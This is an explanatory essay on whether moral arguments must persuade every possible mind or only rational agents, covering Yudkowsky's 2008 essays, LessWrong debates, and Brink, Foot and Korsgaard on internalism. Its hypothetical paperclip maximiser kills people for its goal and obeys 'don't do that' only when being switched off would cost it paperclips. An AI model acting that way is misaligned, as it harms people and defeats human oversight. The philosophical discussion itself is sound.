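# Whether moral arguments must persuade every possible mind or only rational agents

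## The claim that no argument persuades every possible mind

Philosophers who work on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true, have long asked whether a clear-headed person could understand a sound moral argument and remain unconvinced. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the question from people to all physically possible minds and answered that no argument, moral or otherwise, would persuade every one of them. Critics replied that no one needs to deny this, because morality is supposed to bind only rational agents. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because, if the true morality would convince any sufficiently advanced machine, its builders would not need to give it good values.

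*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For example, a realist may hold that torturing a child for fun would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1996) described someone who crosses a room to fetch a tissue so that he can blow his nose and stop an itch. His only final goal is to relieve the itch. *Instrumental rationality* is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever goals one has. The man with the itch shows it if he notices a tissue within reach and uses that one instead of crossing the room.

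The standard example of an agent with great instrumental rationality and no moral concern is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imagined, highly capable AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It might learn metallurgy, trade honestly while that helped it get steel, and then dismantle a city for its iron. It could predict perfectly well what this would do to the inhabitants, but their deaths would affect its choice only if they changed the number of paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports the possibility of such an AI by claiming that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, but Yudkowsky's 2008 argument does not depend on this thesis.

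### The argument

A *possible mind*, in this debate, is any physically realisable system that processes information and acts, however strange its design. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (25 June 2008), Yudkowsky drew a map of such systems. All humans fit into a tiny dot on it, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much from one another. Minds smarter than ours that we would still recognise as people surround the dot, and whatever those minds might grow into lies further out. The rest of the map includes artificial minds that may resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia. Yudkowsky therefore called it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do, because the question assumes that they form a natural class.

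Yudkowsky (2008) made the argument itself a day later, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He considered only minds whose whole design fits into a trillion bits (0s or 1s). There are 2^(10^12) strings of that length, a number with about 300 billion digits. Most of the strings presumably don't describe minds, but the number that do could still be enormous. A claim that all minds have some property is false if a single mind lacks it, so it has, as Yudkowsky put it, two to the trillionth chances to be false. A claim that at least one mind has some property has just as many chances to be true. One mind that rejects an argument is therefore enough to refute the claim that the argument persuades every mind, and the claim that some mind rejects it requires only that one such mind exists.

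The number of possible minds does not by itself prove that every argument has a dissenter. A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* pointed out that "all numbers from one to a trillion are positive" has a trillion chances to be false but is true because of the range chosen. Accepting certain arguments may similarly follow from being a mind. Yudkowsky wrote only that the count "would seem to argue" for a dissenter in every case, and he relies more on his next step, a method for constructing one.

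He pointed out that any thought has to happen somewhere in a physical system. Suppose a machine hears a persuasive argument and assents by having one of its transistors put out +3 volts at time T. We can build a near twin with a small trapdoor underneath the transistor. At time T, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which registers as non-assent. The twin processed the same argument in the same way up to that moment, but it disagrees. This breaks no law of nature, since the builders put the grey man there.

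The recipe works however good the argument is, whether it is a proof in arithmetic, the evidence that the sky is blue, or a case that murder is wrong. Anyone who believes in a *universally compelling argument*, one that every possible mind would accept on hearing it, must suppose that something would stop the grey man. Yudkowsky pictured a little blue woman whom nobody built into the machine, who climbs out of nowhere and strangles the grey man because the argument is so compelling. If the builders did include a blue woman, that machine would accept the argument, but they could have built another without her. He concluded that compulsion is "a property of minds that process arguments" and not of the arguments, so calling an argument compelling describes how it affects a certain kind of listener.

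One objection is that the doctored machine may not be a single mind. A reader imagined a computer copy of himself wired to a device that resets him whenever he hears a certain question, and said he would call the copy a mind and the device something outside it. Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of reply in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, where he remarked that one can always declare anything that reasons differently to be "by definition" not a mind. That is a fair response to people who adjust the definition to save their conclusion, but it has less force against a critic who first gives an independent account of what thinking or agency requires and then argues that the twin does not meet it.

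A second example in the essay involves no tampering. Two observers watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, and each estimates the chance that the next ball will be red. Both follow Bayes's rule, the probability theorem for how a reasoner should revise beliefs given evidence. One uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after r red balls in n draws gives (r + 1)/(n + 2), here 5/7. The other arrives at 2/7. This observer might have been certain from the start, for instance, that the barrel held six red and six white balls and that nobody was putting any back, so that two red balls would now remain among seven. Both calculated correctly but began with different *priors*, the beliefs a reasoner holds before seeing the evidence, and Bayes's rule does not supply a first prior. Yudkowsky allowed that the second prior may be less "reasonable", but argued that nobody can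 retreat from it to a reasoner without any assumptions whom argument alone would convince, because a mind with all its assumptions removed would be, in his comparison, a rock.

Yudkowsky developed the image on 1 July 2008 in *Created Already In Motion*, which starts from a puzzle in Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts A and B, two premises of a proof from Euclid, but not the conclusion, Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs a premise D, that A, B and C together imply Z, and so on without end. On Yudkowsky's reading, the Tortoise has enough premises but lacks a process that adds Z to his beliefs once he believes the premises, and no further premise can replace that process.

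A possible mind may not accept a moral argument's conclusion, or may accept it and not act on it. Suppose the made-up word "fuzzle" takes the place of "right". A mind may believe that pulling toddlers off train tracks is fuzzle and that there is a toddler on the tracks, and still do nothing. It will act only if its design includes a step that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the part of it that controls movement. Telling it that minds with such a step are more fuzzle than minds without one does not help unless it is already disposed to rebuild itself to be more fuzzle.

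### The hope that an AI would find morality unaided

Yudkowsky was arguing against the expectation that any sufficiently advanced AI must discover one great moral principle, so nobody needs to program it. His example was the science-fiction novelist John C. Wright, who by Yudkowsky's account devoted tens of pages in the third volume of a trilogy to a universal morality that must persuade any AI. People who hold a more modest version don't state the principle, but hope that a machine free of human interference will become virtuous by itself, perhaps in ways its makers are too flawed to teach.

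He thought both versions draw on a mistaken picture of programming. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, written earlier the same month, he described how people imagine a ghost inside the computer that reads the instructions and decides whether it likes them. He quoted a tutor's story of students who put comments such as "Now I need you to put these letters on the screen" into their programs and thought the computer would understand them. But the computer has no such reader who could find the code unreasonable and reject it. This does not limit a machine to what its programmers know. The chess computer Deep Blue played better moves than its makers could have written down, because the code they wrote searched for good moves.

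A reader called Roko took up this last possibility in the comments on the later essay. He wrote that some piece of code would be running when a machine smarter than humans told us about our ethical mistakes, but if we already knew what that code was, the machine would not be smarter than we are. This is a reasonable point about how such a machine might surpass us, but it leaves open Yudkowsky's question to him of what in the original design would make the machine look for ethical mistakes and care about correcting them.

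Yudkowsky counted his younger self among those who had held the view he was attacking. In the 1996 message, he argued that superintelligent machines, which he called "Powers", would question every goal they had. They would look for a goal that needed no further goal to justify it, just as a first cause would need no earlier cause. If life had an objective meaning of this sort, the Powers would find it, and it would hold for every observer. He concluded that they "will be ethical", and warned that fixed rules of conduct for robots might backfire.

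By 1997 Yudkowsky had added an argument from expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probability. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility does not affect any comparison between actions. He concluded that one may act as if life has a meaning and, since humans have failed to find it, should build a superintelligence that can. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a later essay of his, traces the error to an assumption he had not noticed making. He had thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound to do it. He had thus assumed that whatever would compel an arbitrary mind to act is what humans mean by "right". According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, his doubts began in 2000, when he realized that some people might want an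 AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He then had to ask how anyone would program such a preference into a machine.

### What does not follow

This diagnosis also explains why the argument does not make morality arbitrary. If "right" meant "able to compel every mind", the grey man would show that nothing is right, but Yudkowsky rejected that meaning. He noted that some people hear "not every mind could be persuaded that the sky is blue" as an admission that the sky's colour is a matter of personal opinion. His argument applies to claims about the sky just as it does to claims about murder. He wrote that validity and objectivity, whatever they consist in, cannot rest on an argument that would persuade every physically possible mind.

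A moral realist can agree with all of this. On the realist's view, moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, so a mind that rejects them is mistaken, and the possibility of such a mind is no evidence against them. Realism may still be false for other reasons. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky argued that "right" and "wrong" would mean nothing to someone who approached them with no starting point. He later gave his own account of the word "should" in *The Meaning of Right*, published on 29 July 2008.

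The argument also leaves open how common the dissenters are, and whether any would exist outside a thought experiment. Yudkowsky granted that some arguments might compel every neurologically intact human being. Several readers thought that the minds anyone would actually build are a similarly narrow group. One, who signed himself "Unknown", expected programmers to give an AI assumptions and ways of arguing that they find acceptable, so that it would reach acceptable conclusions too. Phil Goetz suggested that the need to survive and compete in the real world might leave sufficiently intelligent AIs less varied than human beings are. A much later commenter, writing with modern machine learning in mind, argued more cautiously that a generally capable AI needs an accurate model of the world, so it will tend to believe that the sky is blue and will know what humans value, but that this knowledge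 would not automatically lead it to share those values.

These are predictions about engineering and competition, and the trapdoor doesn't affect whether they are correct. If they are, future machines will agree with human morality because of how people build them and the pressures they face, which is consistent with what Yudkowsky said about compulsion. The trapdoor also does not establish the stronger conclusion of another reader, Prase, who wrote that people who can build an AI that calls murder wrong can surely build one that says the opposite and is no less intelligent. The grey man blocks a single conclusion for no reason, so a critic may fairly call the result a broken machine.

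## The objection that only rational minds need to be persuaded

A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* objected in 2008 that people who defend a moral argument don't usually worry that an irrational mind would reject it. Everyone knows that irrational minds are possible, the commenter wrote, because we meet them every day, so only an opponent "made of straw" would think that an argument could convince all of them. The commenter thought the view worth discussing was that some arguments would compel "any sufficiently rational mind".

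Applied to ethics, the commenter's suggestion about arguments in general becomes the *restricted claim* that a sound moral argument would persuade or move every rational agent. An argument is *sound* if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose somebody gives a sound argument that a factory owner should not dump waste into a river from which a village drinks. The owner may reject it because he is too drunk to follow it, or because he has the delusion that the villagers are robots. Neither rejection would make the argument seem worse. Only an owner who reasoned well and was still unmoved would be a counterexample to the restricted claim.

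Another reader answered that few people would say outright that their arguments should convince absolutely anyone, but that most people present them as if they should. That may be true of how people argue, but getting carried away in a debate doesn't mean holding a theory about all possible minds. Yudkowsky had a better defence against the charge of attacking a straw man, because he had named people who expected any sufficiently advanced AI to accept their moral principle. Their claim also excluded many possible minds, but on the basis of ability rather than rationality. If an AI could be advanced without being rational in the commenter's sense, the claim about rational minds could be true even if the claim about advanced AIs was false.

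### What would refute each claim

Take some moral argument, A. Let P(m) mean that A would persuade or move the mind m, and let R(m) mean that m is rational. The two claims are then:

- Universal claim: ∀m P(m). For every possible mind m, A would persuade or move m.
- Restricted claim: ∀m (R(m) → P(m)). For every possible mind m, if m is rational, A would persuade or move m.

Any mind that A fails to persuade is a counterexample to the universal claim, but it is a counterexample to the restricted claim only if it is rational. Suppose there were just two possible minds: Ann, who is rational and persuaded by A, and Yudkowsky's machine with the little grey man inside, which is not rational and rejects A. The machine would make the universal claim false. The restricted claim would still be true, because Ann is the only rational mind and she accepts A. To make it false, we would have to add someone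 like Carl, a rational man who understands A perfectly but is not persuaded by it.

Yudkowsky's counting argument gives only weak grounds for expecting a Carl, a rational mind that moral arguments don't persuade. The claim that moral arguments persuade every rational mind has only as many chances to be false as there are rational minds. There may be an enormous number of these, but being rational might guarantee being persuaded, just as being between one and a trillion guarantees that a number is positive.

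The grey man guarantees that some mind rejects A, but not that this mind is rational. We could put him into Ann's head so that she rejected A but reasoned as well as before about everything else. A critic can say that this one lapse makes her irrational, and Yudkowsky's construction can't settle whether it does.

His example of the two observers and the barrel comes closer to providing a Carl. If being rational just means following Bayes's rule, both observers are rational, yet the same evidence leads them to different conclusions. To call one of them irrational, a critic has to say that some starting beliefs are unreasonable even if the person holding them calculates correctly. That is plausible, but it requires a richer idea of rationality than Bayes's rule provides.

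### Two senses of "universally compelling"

The disagreement came up again in November 2013 on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's essays. Some readers had taken the 2008 essay to threaten the objectivity of morality, and one had cited it as a decisive refutation of moral realism. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, Chris Hallquist (2013) replied that mathematics and science also lack arguments that every possible mind would accept, and that nobody should conclude from this that either field lacks objective truths.

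A commenter objected that people use "universally compelling" in two senses. Sometimes they mean that an argument would convince anything, including a rock, or a mind that doesn't use *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". The commenter agreed that no argument on any subject could do this. At other times they mean that an argument would persuade any "sufficiently sane/intelligent mind". The commenter thought the arguments for relativity and quantum mechanics meet this standard, since all such minds would eventually accept the two theories, at least as rough approximations. But no argument would get a sane and intelligent paperclip maximiser to value life, beauty or justice. According to the commenter, Hallquist was writing about arguments that would convince anything, while the readers he wanted to reassure were worried about arguments that would convince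 any sane mind.

The 2008 commenter had restricted the claim to rational minds to make it defensible. The 2013 commenter accepted that restriction and used it to contrast physics with ethics. If the contrast is right, the restricted claim is true of arguments in physics and false of moral ones, and the point about rocks does not reassure a reader who fears that morality is less objective than physics. Hallquist partly accepted this objection. In a note added to his post, he wondered whether some readers who said they were bothered by the lack of universally compelling arguments were really bothered by the orthogonality thesis, which concerns intelligent minds in particular.

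However, the 2013 commenter assumed without argument that the paperclip maximiser is sane, and someone who believes the restricted claim will reject that assumption. We therefore need to know what "rational" or "sane" means before we can say whether the maximiser is a counterexample.

### Does "rational" just mean "agrees with us"?

Said Achmiz, another participant in the 2013 discussion, suspected that the word was used only to exclude dissenters. "Sufficiently sane" seemed to him to mean only that a mind uses modus ponens, expects the future to resemble the past, and so on. He called it "a dodge, at best" to keep adding whatever features a mind needs in order to accept our arguments, and then announce that all sane minds accept them.

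To show how easy the trick is, he imagined somebody claiming that every mind finds ice cream delicious. When told of a mind that does not, this person replies that it lacks a certain property, without which we can hardly call it a mind. Nobody would learn anything about ice cream from this. Achmiz asked whether there were any criteria for sanity and intelligence that people had not picked with the conclusion already in mind.

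Tyrrell McAllister defined a sufficiently sane or intelligent mind as, roughly, one with enough of a tendency to draw true conclusions from a wide enough variety of evidence. This definition doesn't mention modus ponens, so our expectation that sane minds will use it also depends on our beliefs that the rule leads from truths to truths and that a mind which reasoned against it would often end up with false beliefs. McAllister added that if a mind somehow lived in an impossible world where modus ponens failed, it would count as sane only if it did *not* use the rule.

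Suppose we define a good thermometer as an instrument that reliably shows the true temperature. Such a thermometer will read about 100 degrees Celsius in water boiling at sea level, but that number isn't part of the definition, and we had to learn it by studying water. McAllister's definition likewise lets us find out which forms of argument sane minds accept, so it answers Achmiz as far as logic is concerned.

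TheAncientGeek gave a different answer: we can find out how a mind works by inspecting its code, not only by watching which arguments convince it. If it has everything a mind seems to need and still disagrees with us, "it may well be we who are wrong". We can use that possibility to test whether a definition is circular. A circular definition would count any mind that disagreed with us as defective for that reason alone, so we could never discover that the mistake was ours. Achmiz jokingly replied that he had plenty of minds around him and would appreciate instructions for inspecting their code. Even with the code, we would need to know what to look for. Two people who disagree about whether a rational mind needs a concern for others can read the same program and still disagree about whether anything is missing from it.

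The paperclip maximiser soon came up as a test of McAllister's definition. Someone asked whether it fails to draw true conclusions about morality and is therefore not sane enough. The reply was that it knows what is moral and just doesn't care. If so, it has no false belief that would count against it under McAllister's definition.

Even if the maximiser has false moral beliefs, or none at all, it may still count as sane, because McAllister required only a *sufficient* tendency to get things right. Hallquist had pointed out that we can easily imagine minds that get along well in the world but are hopelessly crazy about particular questions. His example was a young-earth creationist whom no evidence could persuade, however long he lived, though he left open whether any actual person is like this. Such a man might be an excellent accountant and reason well about cars, medicine and other people's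 motives. If he is rational enough to count as sane, a maximiser that goes wrong only about morality may be too.

A critic could raise the standard and require a rational mind to draw the right conclusion on every subject. That would exclude the creationist and the mistaken maximiser, but also every human being. If no possible mind met the standard, the restricted claim would be true only because there were no rational minds for it to apply to, just as "every square circle is blue" is true in standard logic because there are no square circles.

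### Four definitions of "rational"

The table shows which minds count as rational under each of four definitions. It covers the rock and the mind that rejects modus ponens from the 2013 discussion, the paperclip maximiser, and a human *amoralist*, who understands what other people call right and wrong but has no inclination to act on it. An example is a landlord who agrees that it would be wrong to evict a sick tenant in January, evicts her because the next tenant will pay more, and feels nothing.

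| | Logical consistency | Truth-tracking | Instrumental success | Responsiveness to moral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Only trivially, since it has no beliefs | No | No | No |
| Mind that rejects modus ponens | Yes if it merely fails to draw the conclusion, no if it denies it | No, unless its lapses are rare | No, unless its lapses are rare or harmless | Not reliably |
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes | Yes about ordinary facts, disputed about morality | Yes | No |
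| Human amoralist | Can be | Can be, with the same dispute about morality | Can be | No |

*Logical consistency* is the least demanding of the four. A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. A rock meets this standard because it has no beliefs, so we would add that a rational agent must have some. A mind that believes A and "if A, then B" can be consistent without believing B, as long as it doesn't believe that B is false.

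Most beliefs are a matter of degree, and these need a different test. A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* suggested that "correctness" might mean not being open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for another worth a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar whatever the weather. Her mistake was to treat both rain and no rain as 60 per cent likely, when the two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. She can correct this without caring any more or less about other people, and a paperclip maximiser can avoid the same mistake as well as a moral person can.

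A mind can also be perfectly consistent and never learn from experience. Hallquist quoted an example from Yudkowsky in which a monkey has tossed ten balls into an urn, choosing red with probability 1/4 and white with probability 3/4 each time. Someone who is certain of this draws three red balls. The chance that the next ball is red is still 1/4, because the monkey chose each ball independently and so the first three are no evidence about the rest. This reasoning is correct for that urn, but someone who thought everything in nature worked the same way would never learn from experience, and would still be perfectly consistent.

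McAllister's definition of *truth-tracking* excludes the rock and the person who never learns. It also excludes a mind that rejects modus ponens entirely, since that mind would keep missing conclusions that follow from its own beliefs. The maximiser should track the truth very well on everything except, perhaps, morality.

*Instrumental success* means reliably getting what one wants. In the 2013 discussion, a commenter described a mind that does not want to die, believes that a certain drink would kill it, and concludes that it should have the drink. The commenter set this mind aside because it would die, and proposed considering only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, meaning that they tend to get what they desire more often than they would if they didn't desire it. The commenter thought there might again be universally compelling arguments for such minds, at least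 in mathematics, but did not immediately see how to get any interesting moral ones this way.

Even in factual matters, an agent can succeed without being open to argument. Kaj Sotala replied with Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his job depends on his not understanding it. A tobacco lobbyist may be happier and richer if he never lets himself see that smoking causes cancer. Another participant doubted that any mind could reject something as basic as modus ponens and still function. The answer was that it could deny a premise instead, or reject the rule only in some situations. This seems right, because a mind that never used modus ponens would soon run into trouble, but the lobbyist needs to avoid only a few unwelcome conclusions.

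The definition's mention of desires also matters. Another participant proposed counting a thing as sane or intelligent if it is effective enough in the real world to threaten one's values, and accepted that the flu virus would qualify. Someone then questioned whether the virus could learn mathematics. A virus can kill many people, but it has no beliefs that an argument could change. The maximiser is a more serious test of the restricted claim because it has beliefs and plans.

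*Responsiveness to moral reasons* is the only one of the four definitions that excludes the maximiser outright. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action, such as the fact that it would hurt someone. A mind responds to such reasons if it recognises them and gives them weight when deciding what to do. The maximiser gives no weight to the deaths it causes, so it is not rational on this definition. Nor is our landlord, however shrewd. But many people would call him callous rather than irrational, and a critic who adopts this definition should explain why they are wrong.

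### The dilemma for the restricted claim

The critics can define rationality thinly or thickly. A *thin* definition requires only things like consistency, accurate beliefs about ordinary facts, and skill in getting what one wants. The paperclip maximiser is rational by this definition, so the critics have to show that a moral argument would persuade it. A *thick* definition also requires responding to moral reasons. This excludes the paperclip maximiser, so the critics need not persuade it, but they may have made the restricted claim true merely by definition.

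In 2013, a participant called nshepperd explained why the thin definition is a problem for this objection. He conceded that the general argument against universally compelling arguments does not apply if we consider only rational minds, but thought it was easy to repair. If we have a method for working out which actions cause which outcomes, we can write an agent that uses it to pick whichever action leads to an outcome of our choosing. If f(a) is the outcome the agent predicts from action a, and U measures how well an outcome serves its goal, the agent performs the action for which U(f(a)) is highest.

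Two such agents could be in charge of the same steelworks. They have the same f, so they agree that a certain way of running the furnaces would produce the most steel and poison 50 people. The agent whose U counts lives saved chooses another way, while the agent whose U counts paperclips goes ahead. If we tell the second agent about the 50 people, it learns nothing, because it has already predicted their deaths. If we tell it "don't do that", it will stop only if stopping leads to more paperclips, for example because we would otherwise switch it off. It predicts and plans as well as the agent that saves lives, and it has no trapdoor built into it.

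This agent is a much better candidate for Carl than the machine with the grey man. The example doesn't quite prove that the restricted claim is false on every thin definition, because nshepperd stipulated that the agent's goal stays fixed. Someone might argue that an agent which could think about its own goals would have to revise some of them to remain consistent. But that is a substantial claim about how minds work, and it needs its own argument, because excluding irrational minds doesn't support it.

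James Andrix proposed a different restriction in the comments on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He thought that any rational and sufficiently intelligent AI would adopt his moral principle if nobody had given it any other goals. The principle was, very roughly, that you should increase your ability to think about morality. He argued that an agent that does not yet know what to value has no more reason to do nothing than to do anything else, and that better thinking will help it with almost any goal it might later adopt. His argument does not apply to the paperclip maximiser, which already has a goal.

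His argument also seems doubtful for an agent with no goals. If such an agent has no reason to prefer doing nothing, it seems to have no reason to prefer thinking either. Thinking would serve its later goals, but that matters only to an agent that already cares about achieving them. Andrix did supply a starting point of this kind when he wrote that the initial "ought" was to increase one's utility score. He also admitted that an AI that followed his principle might decide to eat us and turn us into efficient brains, and he did not offer the principle as a way to make AI safe.

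The thick definition has the opposite problem. In its crudest form, we call a mind rational if it meets some thin standard, T, and A would persuade or move it. The restricted claim then becomes

∀m ((T(m) and P(m)) → P(m)).

This means that if A would persuade or move a mind that meets the thin standard, then A would persuade or move it, which is true whatever A is. The paperclip maximiser could do the same by defining a rational mind as one that meets T and responds to arguments for making paperclips. Every mind that was rational in its sense would accept those arguments, and we would be irrational. As Achmiz wrote, we can hardly say that we *expect* sane minds to be convinced if we have defined sanity to require it.

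Few critics would define rationality so crudely. They are more likely to say that a rational agent responds to moral reasons in general. Such an agent would not necessarily accept A, since even a conscientious person might reject a sound argument because it was long and she lost track of a step. The restricted claim therefore keeps some content under this definition. But the definition still excludes the maximiser from the start, because the maximiser is indifferent to everyone's welfare. People doubted the claim because of indifferent minds like this one, not because conscientious people make mistakes.

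The critics would do better to follow McAllister's example and define rationality without mentioning morality, then show that rational agents respond to moral reasons. For modus ponens, we can do the second step by writing out every combination of true and false for A and B. Whenever A and "if A, then B" are both true, B is true as well. For reasoning from evidence, we can check predictions. Hallquist quoted Yudkowsky's description of minds that think something is *less* likely to happen again the more often it has happened. Asked why they keep reasoning in a way that never works, they say that it has never worked for them before. We can see that their predictions keep failing, even though we cannot argue them out of reasoning this way.

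The paperclip maximiser has no such record of failure. It predicts correctly how many people its factories will kill, and its plans succeed. If ignoring those deaths is a mistake, it doesn't affect the maximiser's forecasts or its output of paperclips. A moral realist can fairly reply that some mistakes in pure mathematics, such as a false belief about infinite sets, also never affect anything one does. We would still call such a belief a mistake, and a mathematician might be able to prove that it was one. The realist needs a comparable argument that the maximiser's indifference is a failure of reason, and that argument can't simply assume that rational agents care about other people.

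## Being bound by morality, being convinced of it and being moved by it

The landlord who evicts a sick tenant in January, and agrees that this is wrong, has accepted the conclusion of a moral argument and ignored it. The restricted claim blurs what happened to him, because it says only that a sound moral argument would "persuade or move" every rational agent. There are three things that such an argument might secure:

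- The agent is *bound*. The moral requirement applies to her, whatever she thinks of it.
- The agent is *convinced*. She accepts that it applies to her.
- The agent is *moved*. She acts on it, or is at least inclined to.

A person can be bound by morality, convinced of it or moved by it without the other two. The same is true of a rule that bans parking without a permit on market days. A visitor who has not noticed the sign is bound by the rule but not convinced of it. A resident who reads the sign, agrees that it covers him and leaves his van there anyway is convinced but not moved. A woman with a permit who misreads the sign and drives away is moved by the rule although it doesn't bind her.

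A moral argument fails to convince Yudkowsky's machine with the grey man inside. Whether morality binds the machine is a separate question, and a realist can say that it does. One participant in the discussion of *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* took this view of moral truths in general, calling them "universally applicable (though not universally compelling)". Another pointed out that mathematical arguments can't persuade intelligent people who take no interest in mathematics, and that nobody thinks this makes mathematics less objective.

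### Brink's amoralist

*Internalism* is the view that accepting a moral claim necessarily motivates a person, or at least a rational person. *Externalism* is the view that someone can accept a moral claim, and be bound by it, without being motivated at all. David Brink combined externalism with moral realism in "Externalist Moral Realism" (1986), and his main example was the amoralist. In *Amoralist challenge to internalism* (2005), Chappell defended Brink's argument by imagining someone who says that X would be the right thing to do, but that he only wants what is best for himself and will therefore do Y. He might disgust us, but we seem to understand him. If internalism were true of everyone, nobody could sincerely say what he says.

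Internalists usually reply that the amoralist uses "right" in inverted commas. He means what other people call right, much as an atheist may say that an act is a sin without believing in sin. Brink answered that we can also imagine someone who takes a demand to be a real moral demand, not just a convention, and "yet remains unmoved".

He still had to explain why most people care about doing right. He argued that motives such as sympathy are deeply rooted and widely shared, so most people will want to comply with moral demands that concern others. On this account, moral motivation can be common and predictable without being necessary. The account gives no reason to expect moral motivation in a paperclip maximiser, which has no sympathy.

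The amoralist is a weaker objection to internalism if the view allows for exceptions. Lenman, in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, whose main target is Brink, conceded that moral judgements do not always suffice to motivate us, since people are sometimes weak-willed. A more plausible internalist says that they motivate us unless something interferes. One of Chappell's readers similarly suggested that moral judgements move a rational person "at least to some extent". The landlord would refute this only if he were rational, meant what he said about right and wrong, and felt no reluctance at all. Being able to imagine him saying the words doesn't settle whether he means them. Evidence about real people might help. Another reader referred Chappell to Jesse Prinz, who argues that the data on psychopaths support internalism.

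If Brink is right, a realist doesn't need the restricted claim, at least about being moved. A rational agent could accept a sound moral argument and remain indifferent without making the argument any less sound. But it is then hard to say what being bound by morality amounts to. In *Moral realism*, a critical notice of Brink's book, Copp (1991) objected that Brink's theory cannot explain the normativity of moral judgement, roughly its authority over what we do.

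### Foot's comparison with etiquette

Philippa Foot had already raised a similar difficulty for Kant's followers. Kant distinguished *hypothetical imperatives*, which tell you what to do because of something you want, from *categorical imperatives*, which apply whatever you want. Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) gives the example of telling a traveller that he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home. We take the advice back if we learn he is going somewhere else, but we don't take back "you should not evict her" when a landlord says he doesn't care about his tenant. In this respect moral judgements do seem to be categorical.

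Foot objected that the rules of etiquette are categorical in the same way. For example, the rule that you should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not apologise for his mistake on hearing that the man is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. Yet few people believe that etiquette gives a reason to act to someone who has no interest in it. A rule can therefore apply to an agent without giving him a reason to follow it. The subtitle of Brink's later essay *Kantian rationalism* (1997) lists "inescapability" and "authority" separately, and in these terms Foot's point is that etiquette is inescapable but has no authority over those who don't care about it.

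Foot asked defenders of Kant to explain what gives the moral "should" the authority they claim for it. She rejected the usual answer, that ignoring morality is irrational. An amoral man who agrees that his conduct is immoral is not being inconsistent, because he has never adopted the rule he breaks as his own. Nor is it inconsistent to do to others what you don't want them to do to you. A burglar can consistently hope that nobody breaks into his house. Foot thought that people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and immoral people need not do that. She concluded that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

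Foot considered whether we "have to" be moral in some stronger sense. We have to go along when strong men drag us, we have to stay in bed with a bad cold or suffer for it, and a nurse has to make her rounds at a certain time as long as she accepts her job. Morality is different from all of these because it is supposed to bind even people who are free to disobey, face no penalty and have not agreed to anything. Foot suspected that strict moral teaching leaves us with a *feeling* that we have to be moral, and that this feeling doesn't show that we are bound, just as a sensation of falling doesn't show that we are moving downwards.

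Foot did not think this would destroy morality. A man may want to relieve other people's suffering for their sake and not for his reputation, and he may love truth and liberty enough to make great sacrifices for them. These concerns give him reasons to be charitable and just. Someone without them may have no such reasons, though we can still call him cruel or unjust.

Some internalists would call the amoralist's question "Why should I be moral?" confused, because it asks why he should do what he should do. Chappell replied that the question contains two kinds of "should". The amoralist knows that he *morally* should keep his promise and is asking whether he has any reason to. One of Chappell's readers suggested that everyone could have such a reason if moral action always satisfied some desire that everyone has, and attributed this approach to Foot's earlier article "Moral Beliefs". By 1972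 Foot had given up the article's claim that virtue must benefit the person who has it.

Her argument assumes that people are irrational only when they defeat their own purposes. If ignoring someone else's pain can also be irrational, a villain may be irrational even though he never defeats his own purposes. Foot came to see this as a weakness. In a later essay, quoted in a forum post called *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she wrote that she had still held "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action", which bases an agent's reasons on her desires. Her challenge still stands, even though she changed her mind. Anyone who says that the unmoved landlord has a reason to stop must explain where the reason comes from, if not from anything he wants.

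### Korsgaard's internalism requirement

Hume's followers argue that reasons are based on desires. They say a reason must be able to move the person who has it, or it could never explain why she acted. They conclude that people who aren't moved by moral considerations have no moral reasons. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), which Russell discusses in detail in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. She agreed that reasons must be able to motivate us, but only if we are rational. Her *internalism requirement* is that claims about reasons "must be capable of motivating rational persons".

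Korsgaard's internalism requirement is not the internalism that Brink rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates "judgment" forms of internalism, which concern what happens in people who make a judgement, from "existence" forms, which concern what must be true for someone to have a reason. Korsgaard's requirement is an existence form, so it would apply even to a reason that the agent had never thought about.

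A woman with toothache illustrates why Korsgaard added the condition. She wants the pain to stop, knows that a dentist could stop it and has an appointment, but she doesn't go. According to Hume, she must not really want the pain to stop, or must want something else more, such as to avoid the drill. Korsgaard thought the woman might instead want relief more than anything else and still fail to take the obvious means to it, which she called "true irrationality". Rage, grief or illness can stop a person from acting on a reason. The woman's failure to go would then be a fault in her, not evidence that she had no reason to go. Similarly, a grieving man may follow every step of a sound argument that his son is dead and be unable to believe the conclusion, but this does not make the argument any worse.

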